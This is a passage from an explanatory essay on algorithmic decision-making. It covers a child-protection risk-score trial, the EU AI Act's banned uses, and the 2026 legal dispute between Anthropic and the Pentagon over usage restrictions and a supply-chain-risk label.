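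Child protection provides better evidence for the reply. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills report a randomised trial with 4,681 participants, in which teams of social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely a child was to be removed into foster care. The teams kept full control of the decision and looked at the score in at least 73% of cases. Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children for whom the score was available, although the teams investigated no more families.

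This system is closely related to one of the eight that Wang and colleagues criticise, and it has some of the same flaws, such as predicting removal into foster care as a proxy for abuse. The trial avoids this problem by measuring injuries in hospital records, which neither the tool nor the social workers produced. The teams did not simply investigate the highest scores, so the score seems to have helped by directing their attention to family history relevant to the new report. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the tool than the tool would have done alone, but they could not test this directly because a trial without human decisions was legally and practically impossible.

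The evidence on fairness is weaker. Differences in harm between groups of children roughly halved, but the estimates were not statistically significant, and Black children made up only 4% of the sample. The trial also took place in one county, with a tool designed for that county's workers.

The reply therefore succeeds when somebody has to make the decision anyway, the task is possible, and a trial shows that people end up better off with the system than with the best realistic alternative. That alternative could be the current process, but Wang and colleagues also suggest simple published rules, or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They cite a study in which a model using two facts about a defendant predicted reoffending nearly as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses 137. If a simple rule works as well as a more complicated system, the weaknesses of human judges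 are a reason to choose the rule. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, causes other serious harm.

Even a fair test can favour whatever is easy to count. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) challenges the long-standing comparison between human judgement and statistics on similar grounds. A study that scores judges only by rearrests, for instance, gives them no credit for a sentence proportionate to the crime.

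The reply fails when nobody needs to make the decision. A child protection agency must choose which families to visit, but an employer doesn't have to predict who will resign, because it can ask people whether they are happy. The reply also fails when the objection is that the purpose of a use wrongs people. A fake nude wrongs the person it depicts, even if a human artist would have produced a worse one.

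### What EU law forbids

Some uses are serious enough that a legislature takes the choice away from organisations. The EU's AI Act places duties on the high-risk uses it permits, but it bans others outright. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned:

- manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways that cause significant harm
- scoring people on their social behaviour, where this leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
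- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- building face recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- using real-time remote biometric identification in public places for policing, except in cases such as a search for a missing person or an imminent threat to life.

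A company that breaks one of these bans can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The bans are much narrower than the presumption that Wang and colleagues propose. The word "solely" means that a tool which also considers a suspect's proven past conduct may be legal, and credit scoring remains legal. The bans also don't follow directly from the argument that some systems can't work. If inferring emotions were impossible, it would be equally useless in a shop, where the Act allows it. The Act gives employees and pupils more protection because they can't easily refuse.

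The EU AI Act's ban on nudification apps began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The Digital Omnibus added the ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. By then, the original Act had been in force for 28 months. Other laws could already apply to the images, but a developer that treated the Act as a complete list of unacceptable uses would have seen no objection to the apps. Legal bans work best as a minimum, because legislators usually act only after a harm has become common.

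### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Limits on these uses often come from contracts, and in 2026 a dispute over contract terms reached the American courts.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's account of the court opinion, explains how the dispute began. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept this language. The company refused on 26 February, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in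 the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic's case is partly about the limits of the technology. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement on the day of the refusal that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A developer has seen its model fail in ways that a customer has not, so its judgement of reliability deserves weight. The objection to mass surveillance, however, would apply even to a model that never made a mistake. Anthropic can also argue that a company is normally free to decide what it sells, and that a customer who dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere.

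The Pentagon argues that an elected government answers to voters and courts for how it defends the country, while a software company does not. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, summarises the Pentagon's central point as a right not to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. A commander can't stop mid-operation to ask whether a company's lawyers approve. The government also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence how its models behave was a security risk.

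Neither side's case settles whether the state should decide, because the Pentagon is both part of the state and the customer. An "any lawful use" term allows whatever the law doesn't forbid, and much of that law predates AI. For example, a government might lawfully buy location records on millions of people but lack the staff to read them. A model could make it possible to read them all without any change in the law. If Congress decided which kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons to allow, the company and the Pentagon would have less to argue about, and voters could remove the people who made the decision.

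So far the courts have considered how the government punished the refusal, not who was right about the uses. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation before it, ruling two to one that the department had "ample support" for excluding Claude under a 2018 law on procurement security (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

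On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that the Secretary skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion remains in force until the court agrees to a rehearing.

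The Pentagon could have declined to renew the contract and bought another company's model, leaving each side free to act on its own judgement. The designation goes further because it also covers contractors that use Claude in the department's systems. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic warned American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. A developer that expects to lose government business, and perhaps some other customers, over such limits has a reason to leave them out of its usage policy from the start.
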